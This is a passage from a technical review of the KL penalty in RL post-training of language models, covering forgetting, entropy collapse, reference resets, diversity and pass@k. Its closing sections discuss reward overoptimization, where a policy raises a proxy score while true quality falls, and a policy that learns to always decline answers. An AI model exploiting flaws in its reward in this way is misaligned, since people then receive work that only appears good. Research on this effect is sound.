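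Chen and colleagues also measured less divergence after GRPO than after SFT. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct trained on instruction following, KL(π₀, π) was 2.6 nats after GRPO and 61.1 after SFT on another model's responses. On Countdown, it was 70.6 nats after GRPO and 1,254.7 after SFT. However, their main GRPO runs used β = 0.05, so these figures don't show how far the policy would move without the penalty. The evidence for that is their comparison of accuracy and forgetting at β = 0, along with the unpenalized runs of Shenfeld and colleagues.

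Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues did. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation was 0.52. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on general-knowledge questions, SFT on another model's responses gave a larger divergence than SFT on Llama's own initial responses (48.4 nats against 39.3) but less forgetting (28.9 percentage points against 34.6). They estimated the divergences from only 100 examples, so some of this disagreement may be noise.

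To test SFT on the model's own responses, Chen and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from the initial model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two passes. Apart from sampling error, this target is the reference restricted to correct responses, which is also the distribution that the optimum for a right-or-wrong reward approaches as β approaches zero. Yet training on it caused severe forgetting. A target close to the reference is not enough to prevent forgetting if the model repeatedly fits a small, fixed sample of it. The model forgot much less when they generated new responses at the start of each pass, even though those responses became somewhat outdated before the pass ended.

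A small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) also suggests that forgetting depends on the source of the training text as well as the amount of drift. It measured drift with maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of samples, instead of KL. Reinforcement learning, one SFT run and one distillation run had almost the same drift, around 0.011. But the SFT run retained 83 percent of the model's earlier performance and the distillation run 95 percent, while reinforcement learning caused almost no forgetting. A KL penalty that controlled the size of the drift would not prevent this difference.

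On-policy training also has limits when the new task is far from what the model already does. Chen and colleagues simulated learning with two bell curves, one for existing knowledge and one for the new task. When they moved the new task further from the policy's starting distribution, reinforcement learning began to damage the curve for existing knowledge too. The simulation is simple, but it is a reason to be cautious about extending results from ordinary mathematics training to tasks that require very different behavior.

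### Why small steps don't limit total drift

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, give a mathematical argument that each reinforcement learning step stays close to the policy before it. They first define a target by taking a reference distribution and multiplying each response's probability by exp(reward/β). They then take the policy that best fits this target. For a sufficiently small step, they prove that

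KL(π_new, π) ≤ (1 + a vanishing error) · KL(target, π)

In other words, if the target is near the current policy, the new policy will be too. The result doesn't show that the target is near, and this form of it requires β to be positive.

When there is no KL penalty (β = 0), Zhu and colleagues use clipping to limit the divergence. They assume that clipping keeps every token's probability ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. This limits the log of each ratio, and summing over the tokens gives a limit for the whole response. With ε = 0.2, the limit is 0.223 nats per token, or about 1,785 nats for an 8,000-token response. They also give a tighter limit for small steps, which grows with ε². If we take its leading term to be ½ε², the limit is 0.02 nats per token, which is still 160 nats for the same response.

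Even these limits rely on the theorem's assumption of stricter clipping than GRPO and DAPO enforce. In both methods, updates for other tokens can still push a clipped token's ratio further.

A stricter limit on each step wouldn't limit how far the policy can move over a whole run. Near a policy, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. Suppose each of 300 steps has a divergence of 0.001 nats from the policy before it. The final divergence from the starting policy is about 0.3 nats if the steps go in unrelated directions, but about 90 nats if they all go in the same direction and the approximation still holds. In the example with two correct answers, the policy eventually drops one of them however small the steps are.

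Zhu and colleagues measured this accumulation in a DAPO run without a penalty, where the per-token KL from the starting model rose steadily. They interpret the gradual increase as a sign of constraint. It does show that the policy didn't suddenly jump away, but it doesn't show that the drift would stop at any level. Clipping can't set such a limit because it starts over with every batch, whereas the reference penalty generally pulls harder the further the policy has moved.

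### Clipping, learning rates and short runs

Clipping is unlikely to be the main reason that on-policy training causes less forgetting. Chen and colleagues updated the model immediately after generating each group, so clipping never took effect, yet forgetting was still low in most of their comparisons without a KL penalty (β = 0). Clipping may matter more when the model is updated many times on old samples, but it isn't always needed for training without a KL penalty to succeed.

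Small learning rates better explain why the policy moves slowly. Zhu and colleagues used the AdamW optimizer with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and made four updates per training step for 150 to 320 steps. AdamW typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate per update, so even a weight that always moved in the same direction would change by only about 0.0013 over the longest run. Most weights would change much less because their updates partly cancel.

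Their experiments with higher learning rates also suggest that this restraint matters. They trained models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, and with PiSSA, a variant that starts those matrices along the directions in which the original weights are strongest. At these rates, PiSSA often collapsed early, while LoRA was more stable. Stability therefore depended on both the learning rate and which part of the model the updates changed.

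But a low learning rate doesn't explain the difference between reinforcement learning and SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues tested largely overlapping ranges, from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for GRPO and from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT. Their GRPO rates were at least ten times the rate Zhu and colleagues used. Chen and colleagues list the same learning rate for both methods, 10⁻⁴ for their smaller models and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for their larger ones. On-policy data probably explains much of reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT, while the learning rate helps determine the absolute amount of drift.

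The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that the runs were too short to collapse. Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models with GRPO for one pass through the data, and Chen and colleagues trained theirs for two. If Chen and colleagues' batch sizes count prompts, their runs lasted about 190 to 310 updates. By comparison, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 updates, though with a small penalty.

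Longer training may change more of a model's weights. In a survey of published models, Zhu and colleagues counted the weights that were still identical to the starting model's at the precision used for storage. Three reinforcement learning runs from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model left between 46 and 54 percent of the weights unchanged, while ProRL, a run of more than 3,000 steps from that model, left 38 percent unchanged. ProRL also used a wider mixture of tasks, so run length may not be the only cause, and a changed weight doesn't necessarily mean changed behavior. But the difference is consistent with drift that keeps accumulating, and experiments that stop after a few hundred updates can't show where it ends.

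## Where dropping the penalty fails, and references that move

Most of the runs that did well without a penalty were short and made only a few passes over their problems. Later projects trained for longer, reused a small set of tasks or started from models that could already reason, and some of them did worse without the penalty (β = 0). Others kept the penalty but updated the reference during training, so that the penalty would stabilize the policy without keeping it close to its starting point.

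### Ninety tasks, ninety times

In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) report the clearest failure. They trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday applications. The model carries out a task by writing and running Python code over dozens of turns, and unit tests check the result. AppWorld has only 90 training tasks, and the training method, CANOPY, used all of them at each of its 90 steps, with 32 attempts per task.

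CANOPY puts k3 in the loss with β = 0.0001 and keeps the reference fixed. It makes one update per batch, so clipping never takes effect, and the penalty is the main limit besides the learning rate on how far the policy moves.

Pu and colleagues then repeated the run with the penalty removed and everything else unchanged. The two runs learned almost identically for the first half and separated after about step 70. By step 90 they looked like this, with scores as the percentage of tasks completed:

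| Measure at step 90 | β = 0.0001 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.217 | 0.038 |
| Training reward | 0.997 | 0.984 |
| Development score | 87.3 | 81.6 |
| Test score | 79.5 | 72.5 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.014 | 47,000 |

The unpenalized policy still solved nearly all of its training tasks, so dropping the penalty mostly hurt its performance on new tasks. The enormous gradient suggests that training was also becoming unstable.

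Pu and colleagues argue that recipes such as DAPO can drop the penalty because they have plenty of fresh problems. A policy that sees the same tasks repeatedly keeps reinforcing the same patterns, and its entropy falls. Meanwhile there is less and less to learn, because fewer groups contain both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of such a mixed group among n attempts is

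1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

When the model samples n = 32 answers per prompt, the chance that a group contains both correct and incorrect answers is 81 percent if each answer has a probability p = 0.05 of being correct, but only about 28 percent if p = 0.99. In the remaining groups, only the penalty acts on the policy, which may explain how a coefficient of 0.0001 could matter so much late in training.

The mixed groups that remain are also lopsided. When one of 32 attempts fails, the failure has an advantage of −5.6 and each success has an advantage of 0.18. A few strongly negative updates could have contributed to the instability, although no experiment tested this.

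Because only the penalty changed, the comparison is a fair test of the penalty in this setting. However, Pu and colleagues trained each variant only once, so they couldn't measure the variation between training runs. They estimate the error from sampling test attempts at about half a point, far less than the difference of 7.0 points. They also didn't train on a larger set of tasks with the same recipe, so the role of task reuse remains an inference.

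The penalty didn't always prevent collapse, either. Another variant kept it but split each batch into two updates. Its entropy fell to 0.036, about the same as without the penalty, and its test score was 62.1. Splitting the batch doubled the number of updates, made each one noisier and made the samples slightly stale for the second update, so the cause of the collapse is unclear. The two collapsed runs differed by ten points on the test despite their similar entropy, so entropy alone doesn't explain the scores.

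### Entropy can fall early, even on fresh questions

Task reuse can't explain every failure. Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (*RETOOLSQL*, 2026) trained models to turn questions into database queries. The models used tools to run a draft query and inspect the data before answering. Training made one pass through 6,601 questions, so the policy had little chance to overfit by repetition.

One experiment compared two runs of Gemma 4 E4B, a small instruction-tuned model. One run had no KL penalty, and the other had a penalty coefficient β of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Without the penalty, entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10, collapsing within 40 steps, and accuracy stalled. With the schedule, entropy fell only to 0.20, and the model was still improving after step 100.

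The scheduled run's final accuracy was 2.09 percentage points higher when the model gave its single most likely answer, and 1.96 points higher when it took a vote among 16 answers. The 2.09-point gain is about 32 of the 1,534 test questions. The standard error of that difference would be about 1.7 points if the two models' answers were independent. It is probably smaller because both models answered the same questions, but the accuracy gain is still less certain than the difference in entropy.

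The benefit here came from a temporary penalty, which reached zero while the model was still improving. In CANOPY, the penalty made no visible difference until late in the run. A short test could therefore detect the problem here but miss it in CANOPY.

Low entropy doesn't always stop a model from learning. In Kakkar and colleagues' 31-billion-parameter model, entropy started at only 0.17 and fell to between 0.02 and 0.08 even with the schedule, yet accuracy kept rising.

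Both projects made a single update per batch, so DAPO's higher clipping limit could do almost nothing to keep entropy from falling. Neither project tested whether several updates per batch with DAPO's limit would have replaced the penalty.

### Nvidia's case for keeping the penalty

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which describes Nvidia's work on prolonged training (ProRL), compares these protections more directly. With ordinary GRPO and no penalty, entropy dropped sharply early in training. A penalty with β = 0.0001 reduced the drop, but so did DAPO's higher clipping limit and an entropy bonus that switched on when entropy fell below a target. Nvidia used the penalty together with DAPO's limit because the entropy bonus needed more careful tuning.

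Nvidia started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which could already write long reasoning. Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that the case for removing the penalty often applies to base models without supervised fine-tuning, which have to change a great deal to reason well. When the starting model already reasons coherently, staying close to it preserves that ability.

This is sensible, but they didn't run the same recipe from both kinds of model. The Skywork-OR1 team started from the 7-billion-parameter model in the same DeepSeek series and reached the opposite conclusion because the penalty kept its policy from improving, so the type of starting model alone can't determine whether to keep the penalty.

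### How the KL term can take over

*Scaling Up RL* also reports that when the penalty is kept, the KL term can dominate the loss as training continues, and the policy's updates become smaller. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes the same problem in ProRL, where the accumulated divergence from a fixed reference outweighs the reward after a few hundred steps and training stalls.

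However, the size of the KL term in the loss is a poor guide to its influence. The advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so if the samples are fresh and every response has equal weight, the reward term is zero even when its gradient is large. Any positive KL estimate then makes up the entire loss.

The gradient gives a better comparison. With k3 in the loss and β = 0.0001, the penalty can lower a token's effective advantage by at most 0.0001 when the policy overuses that token. It changes the advantage by 1 only when a token has become about 10,000 times less likely than under the reference. The policy rarely samples such tokens, but a single one would produce a huge KL estimate. Such tokens could explain the sudden jumps in divergence that Nvidia observed, and could disrupt training even if the penalty had little effect on most tokens.

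The stall more likely came from noisy gradients, the optimizer or changes in behaviour that the reward didn't require than from the penalized optimum. With a right-or-wrong reward, even β = 0.04 hardly limits how often the optimal policy is correct.

### Resetting the reference

When validation scores fell or stopped improving, Nvidia's team copied the current policy's weights into the reference, cleared the optimizer's running averages and resumed training. This reset the divergence to zero, so the penalty had no effect at first and grew again as the policy moved away from the new reference.

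A simple calculation shows how resets weaken the connection to the original model. Call the first reference π₀ and suppose that training reaches the penalized optimum before each reset. Then, leaving out the normalizing constants,

π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r(x,y)/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r(x,y)/β) = π₀ · exp(2r(x,y)/β)

After m stages, the policy is the same as after a single stage with coefficient β/m. With β = 1, a starting success rate of 25 percent on a problem would rise to 47.5 percent after one stage, 71 percent after two and 87 percent after three. Each stage keeps the policy near a recent version of itself, but because the reference is reset, the total distance has no fixed limit. Real training stops short of these optima, so the formula describes only the general effect.

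Nvidia's training had eight runs, each continuing from an earlier one:

| Run | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mathematics, code, science and logic tasks, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens | scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | reset, with the same settings | scores rose again |
| 3 | instruction-following tasks added | responses suddenly lengthened because the model repeated answers without stopping |
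| 4 and 5 | penalty for responses that did not end properly | responses became somewhat shorter, and gains eventually levelled off |
| 6 and 7 | 32 responses per prompt instead of 16, with two resets | scores and response lengths rose |
| 8 | limit of 16,000 tokens and 16 responses per prompt | small gains on hard mathematics, larger gains elsewhere |

The best evidence for resetting comes from the first two runs. When Nvidia continued Run 1 without a reset, the score on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, dropped sharply. After a reset with the same settings, the model kept improving. But every reset also cleared the optimizer's running averages, which alone might have ended the instability. Later resets came with more responses per prompt or other changes, so they provide even less evidence about the reference itself.

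Run 1 also became unstable with the penalty in place. Like CANOPY's split-batch variant, it shows that a small penalty can help in some conditions but does not guarantee a stable run. The final model scored much higher than its starting model, with a 14.7 percent gain on mathematics, but that comparison covers the whole recipe and does not isolate the effect of the resets.

### A reference that follows gradually

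Zhang and Ba move the reference in many small steps instead of resetting it all at once. Every ten training steps, their code updates the reference's weights with an exponential moving average:

θ_ref ← η · θ_ref + (1 − η) · θ

Here θ stands for the policy's weights. The recommended η is 0.99, so each update moves the reference 1 percent of the way toward the policy. After 500 training steps, the original model still accounts for 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent, of the average.

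Zhang and Ba analyze a simplified version in which the reference changes after every step and the divergence grows with the square of the distance between the two sets of weights. Take one direction in weight space, let g be a constant reward gradient along it, and let λ measure how strongly a change in that direction alters the model's outputs. With learning rate α, the gap between policy and reference settles at

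gap = α · g / (1 − η + αβλ)

It follows that the policy continues to move at this fraction of its unpenalized speed:

(1 − η) / (1 − η + αβλ)

With a fixed reference, η is 1 and the fraction is zero, so the policy eventually stops where the penalty balances the reward. A moving reference slows the policy without stopping it, and slows it most in directions where a small change in the weights changes the outputs a lot. If β is very small, the fraction is close to one and the penalty hardly slows the policy.

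The update can also overshoot. Zhang and Ba show that the gap remains stable only if αβλ is less than 1 + η for the largest λ. At their settings (α = 10⁻⁶, β = 0.001), plain gradient descent would violate this condition only if λ were almost two billion. They used Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient, so this figure is only a rough indication.

In the mathematics experiments, which trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that Nvidia used, the moving reference raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 50.3 percent with GRPO to 52.8 percent. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose more, from 40.0 to 44.6 percent. On question answering with a search engine, a moving reference alone raised the average from 31.2 to 34.8 percent. Reaching the average of about 42 percent described earlier also required the top-k estimator.

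These results support using a moving reference over ordinary GRPO in the settings tested, but they don't show that the penalty is necessary. Zhang and Ba say that a small positive β prevented collapse when they trained all of a model's weights, and they point to other large training runs that kept the penalty. Such training doesn't always need the penalty, though, since several recipes have trained all of a model's weights at β = 0 without collapsing.

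### When the samples are old

Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs, described earlier, were unstable without a penalty. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how the necessary β depends on the age of the samples.

In their system, some processors write responses continuously while another trains on a stored collection of them. The loss is the squared difference between the two sides of the formula for the penalized optimum:

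( log Z(x) + log(π/π_ref) − r(x,y)/β )²

This loss has the penalty built in and divides by β, so β can't be zero. A 1-billion-parameter model was trained on GSM8K's school mathematics problems while β was gradually lowered from 0.012 to 0.004. Lower final values tended to improve accuracy, but training became unstable around 0.003.

The processors normally exchanged new responses and updated weights every two training steps. Bartoldson and colleagues changed this to every four steps, which raised the maximum age of the most recent samples from three updates to seven. Training was then already unstable with a final β of 0.004, and they had to use 0.005. This is fairly direct evidence that older samples need a stronger penalty, although it comes from one small model and one loss.

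This loss, unlike GRPO's, divides the reward by β, so a smaller β also increases the reward's part of the gradient. The instability may therefore have come partly from larger updates, not only from a weaker pull toward the reference.

### A penalty that either failed or held the policy still

*ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a run that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and no KL penalty. The training reward kept rising, but accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at step 140 and then fell. With 512 prompts per step and a training set of about 17,000 problems, the peak came after the equivalent of about four passes through the set.

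They returned to the peak checkpoint, made it the new reference and continued training with different values of β. With β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, accuracy improved briefly at best and then declined. With β = 1, accuracy remained stable but didn't improve. The pattern was the same with k2 and k3 in the loss. When they used the original base model as the reference, performance deteriorated quickly.

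Some decline is likely after any checkpoint chosen for its peak score, because the peak is partly due to luck. But luck wouldn't explain why the score kept falling or why the same thing happened with several coefficients.

This experiment is close to a single reference reset, but its outcome was very different from that of Nvidia's Run 2. The projects differed in many ways, and no experiment shows which difference mattered. Huang and colleagues made 16 updates per batch to Nvidia's four, and trained only on mathematics, while Nvidia used several subjects. Huang's model was also a base model before DAPO training.

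Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to the direction of the penalty. KL(π, π_ref) penalizes a policy only slightly for abandoning solutions that the reference would have found, so the policy can settle on a few shortcuts that work on the training problems. Consistent with this explanation, they found that raising β reduced KL(π, π_ref) sharply, while KL(π_ref, π) fell much more slowly.

This explanation does not fully account for k3, which failed just as k2 did even though k3 in the loss penalizes roughly the opposite direction, KL(π_ref, π). With 16 updates per batch, stale samples would have distorted both gradients, and small batches may have missed the rare tokens on which k3 depends. Two common implementations failed in this experiment, but other penalties of this kind might still work.

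Their alternative, ARMOR, uses the reference to write training examples. Each group of 16 responses includes one correct response from the reference, which gives the policy a positive example of a solution it might otherwise abandon. The method also replaces both policies in the importance ratio with mixtures:

( α · π + (1 − α) · π_ref ) / ( α · π_old + (1 − α) · π_ref )

In this formula, α is the policy's share of the mixture, about 0.94 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The change allows larger updates on tokens to which the reference assigns high probability. Adding the reference's responses was enough to stabilize training, but the mixture was needed for the highest scores. The extra responses increased the compute used for generation by about 25 percent.

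After 200 more steps, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6 to 45.8 percent. Huang and colleagues selected checkpoints by their AIME 2024 scores, which probably exaggerates the gain on that benchmark, but accuracy also rose on the other two. The policy could still improve when performance declined under ordinary training, so the KL penalty didn't fail because the policy had reached its limit.

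ARMOR also offers some evidence on how quickly a reference should move. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, resetting the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps produced higher peaks than never resetting it. With Qwen3-8B-Base, resetting it at every step gave rapid early gains but later instability. Updating it every step at first and then freezing it worked better. A reference that always matches the latest policy can't preserve anything the policy has just lost. These tests used ARMOR's example responses instead of a KL penalty, so the best intervals for a penalty may differ.

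### Which differences were tested

The experiments that changed only β show that removing the penalty can cause harm, but most of the proposed explanations involve conditions that each experiment held constant.

| Condition | Was it tested separately? | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Task reuse | no | Pu and colleagues used each task 90 times, while Kakkar and colleagues made one pass |
| Run length | only by following the same run over time | CANOPY's runs separated after step 70, and DAPO's score in *ARMOR* peaked at step 140 |
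| Starting model | no | *Scaling Up RL* started from a model that could already reason |
| Age of the samples | partly | Bartoldson and colleagues needed a larger β when they exchanged weights less often |
| Movement of the reference | partly | Zhang and Ba varied η, while Nvidia's resets also cleared the optimizer |

Run length matters within CANOPY. If Pu and colleagues had stopped at step 60, they would have concluded that the penalty made almost no difference. But each extra step was also another pass through the same 90 tasks, so their experiment can't separate the effect of longer training from that of more repetition. The number of steps also isn't a useful threshold across projects, since entropy collapsed within 40 steps in Kakkar and colleagues' small model.

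The starting model is an even less certain explanation. CANOPY, the database model and Nvidia's model all started with some useful ability, which fits the argument for staying near the reference. But *ARMOR*'s unpenalized runs started from base models and also declined, and adding a penalty didn't stop the decline.

The penalty is more useful when training on old samples, but training with β = 0 can fail without them too. CANOPY used each batch for a single update and still lost seven points without the penalty. To separate the remaining explanations, researchers could train the same model for the same number of steps on 90 tasks and on several thousand, each with and without the penalty. Repeating this from a base model and a fine-tuned one would also test Nvidia's argument.

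## What the penalty does to diversity and to exploitation of the reward

Early researchers on learning from human feedback expected the penalty to keep responses varied and to stop the policy from exploiting mistakes in the reward. Mathematically, the penalty guarantees little of either at the small values of the coefficient β that reasoning recipes use, and in most experiments that vary β, it has given less protection than those researchers expected.

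### The odds of two answers at the optimum

At the optimum, the penalty keeps the probability of every response the reference can write above zero, but that probability can be far too small to matter. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the common argument that the penalty prevents collapse because these probabilities stay above zero. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows how small they can be, using the formula given earlier, in which a difference in reward multiplies the reference's odds by exp(difference/β). Suppose the reference finds two answers equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, the better answer is e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. A policy at this optimum would never write the second answer, even though it scores almost as well.

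With a right-or-wrong reward, the optimal policy keeps correct answers in the same relative proportions as the reference model, as shown earlier. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a diversity problem too, because no choice of β makes a rare correct answer more common relative to other correct answers. This problem is milder, though, because the optimum only fails to add variety.

When the better answer is also the rarer one, β decides which of the two the policy prefers. In one of their simulations, the rewards are 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference's log-probabilities are −4.05 and −5.95. The two answers are equally likely at the optimum when

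β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132

At β = 0.15 the more common answer is still 1.3 times as likely as the better one, but at β = 0.1 the better answer is 1.8 times as likely, and at β = 0.01 it is ten billion times as likely. Their probabilities stay within a factor of ten of each other only if β is above about 0.06, but a larger β also leaves more probability on bad answers.

### Collapse that the optimum does not explain

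GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was formatted correctly. Across several values of β and several seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the two integers. In most cases it was 1, which the starting model already preferred.

The objective can't explain all of these runs, although the paper's title presents it as the cause. When rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the starting model's odds, so a run that settled on 2 had moved away from the optimum. The path of training must have contributed, as in the earlier example where small gradient steps eliminated the rarer of two correct answers.

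*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers another explanation. The calculation for a right-or-wrong reward assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy exactly. A real network may not be able to, so training may have to settle for an imperfect policy. Suppose one policy is right 98 percent of the time with a divergence of 2 nats, and a much narrower one is right 99.9 percent of the time with a divergence of 12 nats. The narrow policy's reward is 0.019 higher and its penalty is 10β larger, so it scores higher overall whenever β is below 0.0019. At β = 0.01, the more varied policy scores higher by 0.081. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction, but it suggests why a coefficient of 0.001 might preserve little variety even with a perfect checker.

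### Paying more for rare good answers

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose is to change the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), first picks out the responses in a batch whose reward is above a threshold. Among these it takes the one the reference finds most likely, called the anchor z, and gives every good response y the reward

r(z) + β · log( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) )

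Substituting this into the formula for the optimum cancels π_ref(y), so all good responses become equally likely. In the earlier example, where the correct answers have probabilities 0.20 and 0.05, the rarer one gets an extra reward of β · log 4, which is 0.14 at β = 0.1 and 0.0014 at β = 0.001.

For good responses, MARA turns the KL penalty into an entropy bonus. Subtracting the usual β · log(π/π_ref) from the new reward cancels log π_ref(y) and leaves −β · log π(y) plus terms that are the same for every good response. MARA keeps the comparison with the reference only for bad responses.

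With MARA, many runs on the integer task produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still learned the format. Results on less artificial tasks were modest. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests with one learned reward model and scored it with another. GRPO scored 1.32, MARA with the usual penalty scored 1.45, and MARA with KL(π_ref, π) scored 1.60, each with a standard error of about 0.1. The number of distinct kinds of answer was 3.96, 4.14 and 4.62 respectively, with a standard error of about 0.25. A measure of variety in meaning did not improve. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found about 4 percent more high-scoring molecules at the lower of two quality thresholds, while broader measures of structural variety stayed about the same.

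Long reasoning could cause problems for this method, because a response becomes less probable as it gets longer. If the reference's log-probability averages −0.3 per token, a correct response 1,000 tokens longer than the anchor gets an extra 0.3 at β = 0.001. The bonus would then reward length as well as new ideas.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also changes the reward, dividing it by the outcome's probability so that common outcomes receive less. According to the paper, the pressure to collapse comes from maximizing expected reward, and a KL penalty only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning.

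### Whether the other direction of KL helps

Textbooks call KL(π, π_ref) mode-seeking and KL(π_ref, π) mass-covering. If a single bell curve has to fit a target with two peaks, minimizing the first divergence puts the curve on one peak, while minimizing the second spreads it over both. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this contrast depends on the curve being too simple to match the target. A flexible enough model can match both peaks by minimizing either divergence.

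Adding a reward weakens the intuition further. With KL(π_ref, π) as the penalty, equal rewards still preserve the reference's odds. With unequal rewards, as shown earlier, a worse answer's share still shrinks with β, though much more slowly than under the usual penalty. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a limit for a policy choosing among several strategies. If the best strategy leads every other by at least Δ in reward, and the reference gives the best one probability ν, the others together get at most

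β · (1 − ν) / Δ

With ν = 0.5, Δ = 0.1 and β = 0.001, that is half a percent, enough for training to sample those strategies occasionally.

The direction of the KL matters most when the policy can abandon a behavior completely. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) studies models that lose reward for wrong answers and may decline to answer. If the reference answers each question with probability 0.9, a policy that always declines has a KL(π, π_ref) of log 10, or 2.3 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.023 at β = 0.01. If the reference's answers lose 0.1 units of reward per question on average, always declining scores better than the reference for any β below 0.043. KL(π_ref, π) would be infinite for the same policy, so a penalty in that direction always keeps the policy answering some of the time.

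### Evidence from pass@k

Experiments on this question usually measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is right. A policy that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50 percent at every k. A policy that solves every problem half the time also has a pass@1 of 50 percent, but its pass@8 is 99.6 percent. Pass@k therefore shows whether a policy still finds solutions to many problems, but not whether those solutions differ. A policy that always writes the same correct proof for a problem scores 100 percent on it.

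Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries. Before training, they saved correct responses to the problems that the model solved in at least six of eight attempts. On these problems, their method uses no reward and only penalizes divergence from the saved responses, using either KL(π_ref, π) or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares π_ref and π with their average. On the other problems, it trains on the reward alone, with no penalty.

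The table gives scores on two sets of database questions, Bird and Spider, and on six mathematics benchmarks. The models were trained for Bird. "Single answer" means the model's most likely response, and the mathematics column averages pass@k with k between 8 and 64.

| Model | Bird, single answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
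| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| KL(π, π_ref) | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| KL(π_ref, π) on solved problems | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon on solved problems | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Li and colleagues say that the usual penalty speeds up the loss of diversity. But on Bird, it raised pass@16 by four points over GRPO, matching the result with KL(π_ref, π) as the penalty. On mathematics, runs with the usual penalty scored below runs with no penalty.

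The large advantage of Li and colleagues' method on mathematics is hard to attribute to the divergence alone, because the method also changes which problems carry a penalty and has the model rehearse a fixed set of its own correct answers. The α-divergences, a family that ranges between the two directions of KL, allow a cleaner comparison. As Li and colleagues moved α toward KL(π_ref, π), pass@16 rose from 69.1 to 70.4 on Bird and from 80.1 to 83.6 on Spider. This trend supports their argument, although the mathematics scores didn't rise steadily. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) describes the same family as a tradeoff between precision and coverage. Li and colleagues saw that tradeoff when they had the model rehearse on every problem instead of only the solved ones. Pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6, higher than before training, but single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4, below GRPO.

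When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on mathematics itself, the usual penalty made almost no difference. The average pass@k was 67.7 with plain GRPO, 68.0 with the penalty, and 70.4 and 70.7 with the paper's two methods. For Llama, the penalty lowered the average from 51.8 to 49.6, and no method matched the model's score of 55.1 before training. These results give little reason to add the usual penalty to improve pass@k on mathematics. According to *SAGE* (2026), earlier work shows that a weaker penalty can even raise pass@k, at some risk that training becomes unstable or the model exploits the reward.

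### How far the policy goes and what it gains

To study exploitation, researchers need to know the true quality of responses as well as the score used in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judgment. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model, then trained the policy on a proxy's scores.

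The proxy score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of KL(π, π_ref), the gold score closely followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. This curve peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero at log d = a/b. A policy therefore loses everything it gained once d is e times its value at the peak, or once the divergence is about 7.4 times as large. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, gave higher gold scores.

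Gao and colleagues set β to zero in most of these runs. When they varied it, a penalty made the policy stop at a shorter distance from its starting point, but the gold score at any given distance was the same as without one. They compare the effect to early stopping. At the same distance, the penalized policies had higher proxy scores, so the gap between apparent and true quality was wider.

The penalty can still help by stopping a policy before it passes the peak in true quality, which may be why Ouyang and colleagues found better human ratings at a β of 0.01 to 0.02 than at zero. But a developer could get the same result by saving checkpoints and keeping the best one, and either method needs some measure of true quality to decide when to stop. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. They also used PPO, whose clipping already limits how fast the policy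 changes.

### When a small divergence is no protection

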